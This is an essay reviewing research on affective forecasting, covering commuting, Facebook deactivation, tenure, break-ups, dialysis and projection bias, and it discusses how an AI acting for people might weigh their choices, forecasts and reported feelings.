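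The researchers found that people were less satisfied with their lives when their commutes were longer. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their life satisfaction 0.20 points lower when their commute took an hour each way than when it took no time. This estimate compares the same people at different times, so stable differences in personality can't explain it. For comparison, their earlier work linked becoming unemployed to a drop of 0.67 points. The researchers also looked for benefits that might make up for longer commutes, but people with longer commutes were no more satisfied with their homes and were less satisfied with their jobs, and their partners were no more satisfied with life.

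Moving house and changing jobs are expensive, so some people may be stuck with commutes they would no longer choose. Stutzer and Frey therefore repeated the analysis for 5,560 people who had moved, changed jobs or both, and so had a chance to choose again. The difference for an hour's commute fell to about 0.12 points. The expense of moving or changing jobs probably explains part of the original result, and it could explain more than this comparison shows, because people who move don't always have a good alternative. Stutzer and Frey also estimated that an average commuter, who travels 22 minutes each way, would need about €470 more a month to be as satisfied as someone with no commute. They treat this figure as tentative, and Kaiser and Lepinteur give another reason for caution, since they found that such trade-offs depend heavily on how the points on the scale are spaced.

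The researchers in the commuting study couldn't randomly assign people to homes and jobs. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Those who deactivated it spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook much less and put a lower monetary value on it.

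Random assignment rules out the explanation that unhappy people use Facebook more. But everyone knew whether they had deactivated their account, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected a break to do them good. The result is still a problem for anyone who measures benefit by use, as a system that ranks posts by engagement does. The same people's use would have given such a system different evidence about Facebook's value before and after a month without it.

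### Mistakes and other goals

When people choose an option that makes them less happy, they may have misjudged it or knowingly chosen something other than happiness. An AI that respects people's aims should warn them in the first case and mostly leave them alone in the second.

Benjamin and colleagues' survey is the best evidence that people knowingly give up some happiness for other things, because it asked them what they expected at the time of choosing. A student who says she would be happier following her interests, but picks the practical career, can't have picked it because she expected it to make her happier. Students also rated the options on 11 other aspects of life. Their own expected happiness predicted their choices far better than any other aspect, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also mattered after the researchers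 accounted for expected happiness. In the career scenario, expected happiness alone explained 24% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37%.

When the researchers asked students directly, only 7% said any such conflicts in their answers were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained that they had weighed their own happiness against that of their family and friends, or against long-term career success.

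Some of the choices look like failures of self-control, but that can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also asked many respondents which option they would want themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases this differed from the one they said they would choose. Purpose, family and the other aspects still mattered when the researchers left these cases out, and when they analysed the choices people wanted to make instead of the ones they expected to make.

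The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have argued that people in such experiments are unknowingly making a mistake, because they give too much weight to things they can count, such as money, and too little to how they will feel. Asking people whether they made a mistake can't settle this. Someone who overrates money will probably also think she was right to choose it, so both accounts predict that people will say they'd rather have the money. The example of the apple and the orange doesn't settle it either, because neither offers more of anything people can count.

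Stutzer and Frey favour the explanation that people commute because they wrongly expect to get used to the journey. But their data don't include people's expectations, and Benjamin and colleagues' results suggest another possibility. If people want money for reasons beyond their own satisfaction, a commuter may knowingly accept lower life satisfaction in return for a well-paid job far from home. Stutzer and Frey found no benefit to commuters' partners, which is some evidence against the idea that commuters make this sacrifice for their families, though the study didn't look at children.

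The Facebook experiment gives more reason to think that people's choices were mistaken. People who had knowingly traded some happiness for news and contact with friends would have had little reason to value Facebook less after a month away. Some participants seem to have learned something about life without it. But they could also have valued it less because they had lost the habit, in which case the month changed what they wanted rather than correcting a mistake. Participants also became less informed about the news, and they may have cared about being informed for its own sake.

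An AI could distinguish between these cases better than past studies have if it recorded what a person expected before a choice and what she reported afterwards. Suppose she takes a job with a long commute. If the commute turns out to be as unpleasant as she expected, she probably had other reasons for taking the job. If she expected to get used to it and didn't, she misjudged it.

### Showing an AI what one wants

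People can also instruct an AI through their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, describe in writing how an AI should choose for them, and then make 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices when given a participant's earlier choices, 71% when given the written instructions, and 65% when given no information about the participant. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions, as long as they weren't between lotteries where almost everyone would choose the same way.

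Choices seem to have an advantage because people have difficulty describing what they want. When Claude wrote the instructions itself, after seeing a participant's first 13 choices, predictions based on those instructions were right 73% of the time. A conventional economic model of attitudes to risk, with the same kind of choice error as the Boltzmann model, did about as well as the AI and was right 75% of the time. Participants were poor judges of which version suited them. When one version predicted their choices better than the other, 56% picked the better one to decide for them, which chance could explain.

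Ellis and Huang measured participants' preferences but did not ask them how they felt about a lottery or its outcome. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the participant's next choice, even if that choice was a bad one, so an AI that copied someone's consistent mistake would score well.

Some of the lotteries illustrate this problem. Many people prefer a sure sum to a gamble for a larger one, but switch to the gamble when the chances of winning either sum shrink by the same factor. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't allow this switch. The advantage of choices over written instructions in guiding the AI was largest for participants who showed patterns of this kind more often. It isn't clear whether an AI acting for these participants should reproduce the pattern or correct it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed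 about the rational answer to a closely related problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

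## How well people predict their own feelings

The simplest way to find out how the commuter will feel on the train is to ask her. Her answer is an affective forecast, which people also make when they decide whether to marry, move house or change jobs. Psychologists have been testing the accuracy of these forecasts since the 1990s. In the early studies, people seemed to be poor forecasters. Later work suggests that they are fairly good at predicting which days or events will feel better, but worse at predicting how bad the bad ones will be and how long the feeling will last.

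### Tenure, break-ups and student housing

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared people's predictions of how happy they would be some time after an event with the happiness of people who had been through it. In one study, 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin predicted their general happiness, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the years after winning or failing to win tenure (a permanent academic post). Another 67 people who had already faced the decision, 20 of whom had been denied tenure, reported how happy they were.

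| Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure, years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| No tenure, years 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure, years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| No tenure, years 6 to 10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

Assistant professors predicted that they would be 2.48 points happier in the first five years after getting tenure than after being denied it. Among people who had received their decision within the past five years, the gap was 0.53 points, which could be due to chance. The predictions for later years were about right. The average happiness of those recently denied tenure, 4.71, came from only seven people, and the researchers advise caution about it.

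Students made a similar error about break-ups. Those who had never been through one predicted a happiness of 3.89 two months afterwards, but students who had split up with someone in the previous two months averaged 5.42, no lower than the predictors' own average of 5.27. Predictions about new relationships were more accurate. Single students predicted a happiness of 5.79 six months into one, and students in relationships averaged between 5.7 and 5.9.

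Both studies compare different people, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that the students who would suffer most from a break-up may be the ones who avoid it, and the professors who most dread failure may work hardest to prevent it. They therefore also followed a single group, voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, had predicted that their happiness a month after a defeat would be 4.07, but they reported 5.33. However, the researchers reached only 25 of their 57 voters by phone.

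In 2003, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied students' predictions of their own happiness at a university that assigned halls of residence by lottery, so students in the popular halls were not happier people to begin with. Students expected their hall to make a large difference to their happiness, but a year later those in popular and unpopular halls were about equally happy. They had based their predictions on location and buildings, which varied a lot between halls, and had given too little weight to social life, which varied much less. If an AI helped someone choose a flat by asking how happy each one would make her, its advice would probably reflect the same error.

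### Why forecasts go wrong

One cause of such errors is focalism, the habit of thinking only about the event itself. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win and leave out the deadlines, car repairs and visits from friends that will also fill the week. The students in the lottery seem to have focused on the buildings in a similar way.

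People also overlook how they adapt. Gilbert and colleagues describe a "psychological immune system", the ways people explain away, reinterpret and make the best of bad news, mostly without noticing. For example, before the election, the Texas voters who supported Richards rated Bush as a prospective governor at 2.93 out of 7 and expected to think no better of him if he won. A month after his victory, before he had taken office, they rated him at 3.60.

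In a laboratory experiment, researchers gave students an unflattering personality assessment. They told some students that it came from a computer program and others that it came from a team of skilled clinicians, whose verdict is harder to dismiss. In this and two other experiments, people asked to predict their feelings expected their distress to last equally long whether or not the bad news was easy to explain away.

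If this were the only cause, people would overestimate bad feelings but not good ones, because they have no similar need to explain away good news. The first three studies in *Immune Neglect* fit that pattern, with a sizeable error for bad events and almost none for good ones, but in other studies people overestimated good feelings too. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, a laboratory study from 2022, 42 people expected their good feelings after a good outcome to average 7.05 and reported 6.35. They expected their bad feelings after a bad outcome to average 6.29 and reported 5.78. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with what they later reported. Moving into a home they had bought was associated with higher satisfaction, but buyers overestimated how much of the gain would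 last.

A different kind of error comes from the forecaster's state when making the prediction. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. They varied whether the workers were hungry when they chose and whether the snack would arrive at a time of day when people are usually hungry.

| When choosing | When the snack would arrive | Chose an unhealthy snack |
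|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 42% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 56% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 26% |

People did allow for their future hunger, but their present hunger also affected the choice, although it would be long gone when the snack arrived. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin later called this projection bias and wrote it as a formula. If *u*(*c*, *s*) is how good an outcome *c* is for someone in state *s*, then a person who is now in state *s*′ predicts

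(1 − *α*) × *u*(*c*, *s*) + *α* × *u*(*c*, *s*′).

With *α* = 0 the forecast is correct, and with *α* = 1 the person assumes she will feel exactly as she does now. As a rough illustration, we can treat the percentages in the table as if they measured value. This gives an *α* of (42 − 26) / (78 − 26), or about 0.31, for hungry workers who chose for a time when they would not be hungry. For workers who were not hungry but soon would be, it is (78 − 56) / (78 − 26), or about 0.42.

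Loewenstein calls the general problem the hot-cold empathy gap. Someone who is calm underestimates how much pain, craving or fear will change what she wants, and someone feeling one of these has trouble imagining being without it. A person who asks an AI late at night whether to quit her job may be predicting next year's feelings partly from that evening's exhaustion. If the AI asked her again on a Saturday morning and she answered differently, it would have some evidence of how much her state was affecting her prediction.

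### Whether the question caused the error

Most early studies asked people how happy they would be "in general" after an event. Suppose a voter's candidate has lost. A month later, she feels like a 2 out of 10 when she thinks about the election, which takes up 5% of her waking hours, and like a 6 the rest of the time. Her general mood is then 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.8. If she had predicted a 2, she might have badly misjudged her general mood, or she might have taken the question to be about the election and answered it correctly.

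Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the impact bias arises because people misunderstand the forecasting question. They had people predict, and later report, their feelings about an event (an election or an exam grade) and their feelings in general. People accurately predicted their feelings about the event. They overestimated only when the researchers asked them to forecast their general feelings and later asked how they felt without mentioning the event. Most people had taken the forecasting question to be about the event, and clearer wording reduced the error. Levine and colleagues also found this pattern when they statistically pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis.

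Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection in 1998. In their view, a voter who fails to realise how rarely she will think about the election has made a real mistake, called focalism. They also designed their laboratory experiments so that people reported their feelings only minutes after the bad news, when they could hardly have forgotten it, and people still overestimated their distress. Wilson and Gilbert defended the finding again in a 2013 reply, *The impact bias is alive and well*. Levine's group answered that the bias was, like Schrödinger's cat, both dead and alive.

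The effect of the clearer wording is good evidence that some of the measured bias came from the questions. But asking about the event doesn't always remove the error. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people to name a pleasant or unpleasant event in their own lives that was four weeks away, such as a grandson's birthday or having to give relatives bad medical news. People predicted how they would feel about it afterwards, from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), and the researchers phoned them within eight hours of the event. The average forecast was 6.99 and the average report was 7.49, with a larger gap for unpleasant events. People had overestimated how bad they would feel about the unpleasant events, which is the usual bias, but had slightly underestimated how good they would feel about the pleasant ones.

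Even if Levine and colleagues are right about the questions, an AI that adds up feelings over time needs to know how often people will feel an emotion and how long it will last, as well as how strong it will be. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (Carlson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) later found that people predicted the strength of their feelings more accurately than their frequency or duration, both in a study of an election and in one of 178 medical students waiting to learn where they would train as doctors. The students predicted how happy they would feel on an evening in the week after the announcement, and then reported how they felt on such an evening. They also said they had relied more on strength when ranking the training programmes.

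Carlson and colleagues see this as good news about people's decisions, since people rely most on what they predict best. It is less reassuring under the adding-up rule. Suppose someone correctly expects to feel −4 whenever she thinks about a job rejection, but expects to think about it for 60 hours over the next month when she will actually do so for 20. She will expect a total of −240 instead of −80. An AI could ask her how bad the rejection will feel and estimate the hours from other people's experiences or her own past disappointments.

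### Forecasts of ordinary days

In 2012 Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling pooled earlier studies and showed that how well people predict their feelings also depends on how accuracy is measured. People had poor absolute accuracy, because the levels of feeling they predicted were off, but reasonably good relative accuracy, because those who predicted stronger feelings tended to have them. Most of the research had concerned elections, football matches and other unusual events. Moeck and colleagues tested both kinds of accuracy in everyday life.

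The 209 Australians in their first study, whose momentary reports appeared earlier, also predicted at the start how they would feel over the coming week, and each evening how they would feel the next day. The table compares those forecasts, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the two measures of how they then felt.

| Feeling and period | Forecast | Average of momentary reports | Later rating of the whole period |
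|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, next day | 46.6 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| Negative, next day | 29.5 | 23.7 | 29.5 |
| Positive, next week | 46.7 | 43.4 | 48.9 |
| Negative, next week | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.6 |

Next-day forecasts were about 3 points too high for positive feelings and 6 points too high for negative ones, compared with momentary reports. The error for negative feelings disappeared when the researchers used evening ratings instead. In forecasts of a bad week, people overestimated their negative feelings by 16 points compared with momentary reports and by 8 compared with their own ratings at the end of the week. A programming error left only about 157 people for that last comparison. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts resemble later ratings because people draw on memory for both. If so, an AI that checked people's forecasts against their memories would overestimate how well the forecasts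 predict experience.

The errors also depended on the emotion. People overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would feel the next day, but their predictions of how relaxed and peaceful they would feel were accurate or slightly too low. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) found that recent studies had reported overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts, and that almost none had examined calm, pleasant emotions. The field may be known for finding large errors partly because researchers have tended to study exciting events.

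People could only roughly tell their better days from their worse ones. When someone forecast a day 10 points more positive than her usual forecast, her momentary reports that day averaged 2.6 points above her usual level. The corresponding increase for negative feelings was 2.5 points. Differences between people seemed much more predictable. Someone whose forecasts were typically 10 points more positive than other people's also reported feeling about 8 points more positive, though some of that agreement may only reflect how people use the scale.

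An AI that kept a record of someone's forecasts and reports could use these results to correct her next forecast:

estimate = her usual report + 0.26 × (her forecast − her usual forecast).

If she usually reports 45, usually forecasts 48 and now expects tomorrow to be a 68, the estimate is 45 + 0.26 × (68 − 48) = 50.2. She is probably right that tomorrow will be better than usual, but by about 5 points rather than 20. The 0.26 is an average over all the participants, and with enough data the AI could replace it with her own figure.

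In their second study, Moeck and colleagues analysed two weeks of diaries from 69 local college students and Stanford alumni. Each morning, people named the event they were least looking forward to that day and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how it would make them feel. In the evening they rated how it had made them feel. They expected slightly more negative feeling than they reported (1.86 against 1.71) and slightly less positive feeling (1.59 against 1.76). The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large as the overall error for negative feeling, but people predicted sadness and disgust accurately. Forecasts tracked differences between events better than they had tracked differences between whole days. When someone expected an event to feel 1 point worse than usual, it felt about half a point worse.

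Both questions in the diary study were about the event itself, so the kind of misunderstanding Levine and colleagues describe can't easily explain the remaining bias. But that bias was small, about 4% of the scale, and so was the sample. Before rating their feelings, people also had to say whether the event had gone as expected, which may have influenced their ratings.

### Asking a stranger instead

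If people imagine events badly, they might predict their feelings better by relying on someone else's experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested this idea. In one experiment, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man. Some saw his profile and photograph, while others saw only how much another woman, a stranger, had enjoyed her date with him. The women who saw the stranger's rating made much better predictions, with 49% less error according to Time. Even so, three-quarters of the women thought the profile would have helped them more. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted their reaction to an evaluation by their peers, had a similar result.

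National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* explains that all the women saw both the profile and the rating after making their predictions and before the date. This kept the two groups' dates comparable, but the rating could have helped cause the feelings it predicted if reading that someone else had enjoyed the date made the women enjoy it more.

How well a stranger's report works depends on how much people differ. Suppose that reactions to an experience have a standard deviation of *σ*, and that the stranger is a random member of the same group who reports accurately. The average squared error from copying her report is 2*σ*², because both she and the forecaster may differ from the typical person. If the forecaster's own prediction has a constant bias *b* and a random error with standard deviation *τ*, its average squared error is *b*² + *τ*². The stranger's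 report is therefore better when

2*σ*² < *b*² + *τ*².

If someone's forecasts of her own feelings run 15 points too high, with a random error of 10, her average squared error is 225 + 100 = 325. When people react to an experience in much the same way (*σ* = 10), a stranger's report has an average squared error of 200. When their reactions vary more (*σ* = 20), that error rises to 800. Averaging many strangers' reports would reduce it to 400, still worse than her own forecast. A stranger's report should therefore be a good guide to a dentist's drill but a poor one to a silent meditation retreat.

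The formula also assumes that the stranger's report is accurate and that she resembles the forecaster. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert says the report must be recent, because people are bad at remembering how happy they were. The article recommends asking someone who has just got off a cruise ship whether you would enjoy a cruise. But passengers chose to go on a cruise, so someone who hates crowds would learn little from them.

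People who get a stranger's report also discount it. In *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked 591 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine developing a medical condition and predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some were told only that ten people with the condition averaged 6.5, some read only a description of kidney failure and dialysis, and others got both. Predictions were highest with the average alone and lowest with the description alone. Even people given only the average predicted less than 6.5 for themselves. The researchers treat 6.5 as the best available estimate because nobody in the study developed the disease. Outside the study, people nearly always know something about the event, so an AI that just passed on other people's ratings would probably correct only part of the error.

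### Experiences one cannot imagine beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that people facing some choices can't predict their feelings at all. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she considers experiences, such as becoming a parent, that are transformative in two ways. They teach a person something she can learn only by having them, so she can't imagine beforehand what they will be like. They also change what she most cares about, so even if she could imagine the experience, she would not know how much she would come to value it. Paul concludes that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each future and picking the one that seems best.

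In *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Mathony and Messerli (2022) reasoned that if Paul is right, people should predict their happiness less accurately after transformative experiences than after other ones. Of the 84 studies in the meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues, they kept those that had asked about happiness in general. Four of these studies, with 926 participants, concerned transformative experiences, and 44, with 4,104 participants, concerned other events. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for the rest. They concluded that people forecast their happiness equally accurately in both cases, and that Paul's main argument is mistaken if happiness forecasts are a fair test of it.

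The evidence is weaker than the close match suggests. The statistical test treated participants as the units of comparison, but the studies also differ in their events, questions and delays, and four studies can't show what transformative experiences are like in general. Most studies of this kind also compare one group's average forecast with another group's average report. They can show how much people overestimate the effect of an illness on average, but not whether a particular person could predict her own reaction, which is what matters for her choice.

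Paul's argument about changing values is harder to test with happiness ratings. Suppose a woman who loves her quiet, independent life correctly predicts that she would be just as happy if she had a child, because she would come to care about other things. She still has to decide whether to judge that future by her current values or by the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to discover what the new life is like, which she can answer without predicting how it will feel.

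Asking other parents doesn't fully solve the problem either, Paul argues, because the woman doesn't know which similarities between her and them matter for happiness. An AI with reports from thousands of people, collected before and after they had children, might learn which ones do. It could then give her a better forecast than her own, but it would still need a way to choose between her current values and those she would have as a mother.

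## How well people predict other people's feelings

An AI that doubts a person's forecast of their own feelings can ask someone else, such as a relative, a doctor or a member of the public. They make some of the mistakes that people make about themselves, as well as some different ones.

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their satisfaction with life, and with 11 aspects of it, from −5 to +5. Others predicted the ratings of a student at one of the other universities who shared their values and interests. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, adjusted for demographic differences.

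| Aspect of life | Difference in students' own ratings | Difference Midwesterners predicted | Difference Californians predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate overall | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Both groups of students knew that Californians would like their weather more, but they wrongly expected this to make Californians more satisfied with their lives. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which someone who judges a whole while attending to one part gives that part too much weight. Students rated climate as more important to the well-being of someone in the other region than to that of someone in their own (3.28 against 3.06 out of 5). When the researchers adjusted for how satisfied students expected the other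 person to be with the winter weather, the predicted advantage of California disappeared.

The illusion can also affect what people report about themselves. In an earlier study that Schkade and Kahneman describe, the correlation between students' happiness and how many dates they had had in the past month was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. If an AI discussed a user's love life and then asked how happy she was, her answer would probably be partly about her love life.

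The California result concerns how satisfied people are with their lives, not how they feel from moment to moment. Schkade and Kahneman think the regions differ in how pleasant some experiences are, since "it is not nice to be cold and wet", but that people don't think about the weather when they rate their lives. Californians might have reported feeling slightly better in January if they had been asked how they felt at that moment. The students may therefore have been less wrong about how other people feel than about how they judge their lives.

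The researchers also asked 119 students how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated that paraplegics are in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% for bad moods and 53% for good ones. The researchers did not ask any paraplegics, so we can't tell which estimates were closer. But a stranger has little to think about except the paralysis, while a friend also sees the person eating lunch and gossiping.

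### Forecasts for oneself and for others

People may also make larger errors about others than about themselves because they know less about how others cope. The psychologist Eric Igou has argued that this is why people overestimate how badly and how long a setback will affect someone else, and he found that they made smaller errors about people they knew well. In a related result from the California survey, students rated their own lives at 2.79 on average but expected a similar student elsewhere to answer 1.99.

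In *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, Barkan (2024) looked for such a difference in decisions about gambling. In her first experiment, 120 students in Israel considered pairs of identical gambles, each with an even chance of winning or losing. They had to play the first gamble, but before playing they planned whether to accept the second after a win and after a loss. They could revise the plan once they knew the result. One group decided for themselves, while the others guessed what an ordinary student or a close friend would do. The table shows how often they accepted the second gamble.

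| Deciding for | After a win: planned, then revised | After a loss: planned, then revised |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 63%, then 56% | 58%, then 65% |
| An ordinary student | 68%, then 47% | 44%, then 65% |
| A close friend | 42%, then 62% | 68%, then 52% |

Students changed their own decisions by 7 percentage points and their guesses about other people by 16 to 21. Barkan interprets this difference as a larger impact bias when people judge others. In her account, a person who wins or loses gets used to the result, but an observer only imagines it and so keeps overestimating its impact.

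This is weak evidence about forecasts of feelings, because the experiment measured choices and there was no actual student or friend whose behaviour could be used to check the guesses. A guess that changes a lot is unstable, but the first version could still have been more accurate. In a second experiment with 167 students, the pattern for close friends appeared only among those who scored highest on an empathy questionnaire.

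### Feelings that people hide

Studies that compare people's guesses with others' own reports find errors, but not always in the direction that the work on paraplegia would suggest. *Misery has more company than people think* (Jordan et al., 2011) found that students underestimated how many of their peers had common negative experiences, but did not underestimate positive ones. Even with peers they knew well, people underestimated negative emotions and overestimated positive ones, partly because those peers suppressed their negative emotions more than their positive ones. People who thought negative experiences were rarer among their peers were also lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, though the study can't show which caused which.

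*The Complex Misestimation of Others' Emotions* (2025), a preregistered replication of two of these studies, reports in its title that people underestimate how common others' emotions are and overestimate how strong they are. Under the adding-up rule, these errors have opposite effects on the total. If a student feels lonely at −2 for ten hours a week, her loneliness totals −20. A friend who imagines three hours at −4 gets −12, which underestimates the total even though the friend overestimates how bad each hour is.

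This may also explain why observers can underestimate how happy paraplegics are and overestimate how happy their classmates are. A wheelchair is always visible, so an observer can easily imagine that the disability affects how its user feels all day. A classmate's loneliness has no such visible reminder, and the observer may never have noticed it.

Couples do somewhat better. According to *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions*, people can generally tell to some degree when their partner feels worse, but meta-analyses conflict on whether they overestimate or underestimate those emotions on average. For positive emotions, *Love Lost in Translation* found that people tracked their partner's feelings during conversations about love, slightly underestimated them, and projected their own feelings onto the partner. A spouse may therefore be better at judging which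 days are good than how good they are, much as people are with their own feelings.

### Projecting one's own state

Thirst is a clear example of a passing need that people project onto others. In 2003, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost in the woods without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely to think thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger than people who were about to exercise. Participants seemed to imagine how they would feel in the woods and assume the hikers would feel the same.

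The formula for projection bias needs only a small change to cover this. If an outcome *c* is worth *u*(*c*, *s*₁) to a person in state *s*₁, an observer in state *s*₂ predicts

(1 − *α*) × *u*(*c*, *s*₁) + *α* × *u*(*c*, *s*₂),

where *α* is how far the observer projects. If being without water is a −4 for a hiker, and a thirsty observer would find it a −8, then an *α* of 0.25 gives a forecast of −5.

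How much people project their own feelings onto others seems to depend on whom they are judging. Bownds (2012), in *We don't project our visceral states*, reproduces an abstract by Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth describing two experiments. People outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst. Both effects disappeared when the other person held opposing political views. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, also report that projection depends on similarity, and that people projected thirst more when they had not been able to quench it.

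Projecting less does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate. A thirsty person who ignores her own thirst when she judges how thirsty a political opponent is may rely on a stereotype instead, which could be less accurate. Projection can help when people are similar. In a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch, married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their partner shared their own.

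### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) found that the usual advice for understanding other people, to put yourself in their place, did not consistently make people more accurate. If anything, accuracy fell slightly. In its 25 experiments, people judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, tried to spot lies, or predicted a partner's preferences. Instructions to take the other person's perspective made people rely less on their own views in some cases. Of 336 online workers who read about such an exercise, 68% expected it to make people more accurate.

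The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others first spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements, without using the scale.

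| Preparation | Average error in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they got exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 1.15 to 1.21 | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who asked their partner about half the statements improved only on that half, where they had already heard a version of each answer. The researchers had chosen statements on which people's opinions were unrelated, so people could learn little about one from another. People also judged their own accuracy poorly. Those who had only imagined their partner's day believed they had got more than three times as many answers right as they had.

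This experiment was about opinions the partner already held and could report. An AI can also ask someone how she feels today, and it should usually prefer her answer to a guess. But if it asks how she would feel after losing a kidney, she has to imagine the feeling, just as the AI would.

### Life on dialysis

Illness is a good test of such forecasts because researchers can compare what healthy people imagine with what patients report. In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance found that patients on dialysis rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people expected 0.39. Later studies found similar gaps for other serious conditions, which is one reason it matters whose ratings health agencies use.

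Those ratings were summaries, so patients might have exaggerated them to avoid seeming to complain, or remembered their good moments better than their bad ones. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested this by recording people's moods in the moment. It studied 49 patients with kidney failure who spent about three hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that filtered their blood. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that prompted them at random times to rate their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, they estimated their mood for that week. They also estimated what their mood would be if they had the other group's health.

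| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary reports | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled for the same week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for a typical dialysis patient's life | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The patients' recall matched their momentary reports, so they were not exaggerating. The difference of 0.13 points between patients and healthy people could be due to chance. With samples this small, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.3 points, but healthy people had imagined a difference of more than 1 point.

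Healthy people also got the sign wrong, forecasting negative scores when the patients themselves reported positive ones. Zero is neutral on this scale, so under the adding-up rule an AI that used the forecasts would count each additional year on dialysis as a loss, even though the treatment keeps these patients alive. An AI that used the patients' reports would count each year as a gain.

Only 35% of the eligible patients took part. Most of those who declined answered a single question about their usual mood, and they averaged 0.74, so the researchers had no sign that happier patients were more likely to volunteer. But they excluded patients with dementia and those who could not see, hear or read, and they could not include anyone who had died or stopped the treatment.

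### How far people adapt

Riis and colleagues conclude that the patients had largely adapted. But their study compared different people at one time, so it couldn't show any patient's mood falling and then recovering. Surveys that follow the same people for years have found less adaptation. Richard Lucas reported in 2007 that when people in Germany and Britain developed a long-term disability, their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards. Using British data, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated in 2008 that people recovered about 30% to 50% of the initial drop, depending on how severe the disability was.

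These results may be compatible with the dialysis study, because someone who can no longer work may judge that her life has got worse and still enjoy most afternoons. Medical conditions also differ, and the people who get them may differ too. An AI would be wrong to replace the assumption that illness makes people miserable with the assumption that they get used to anything.

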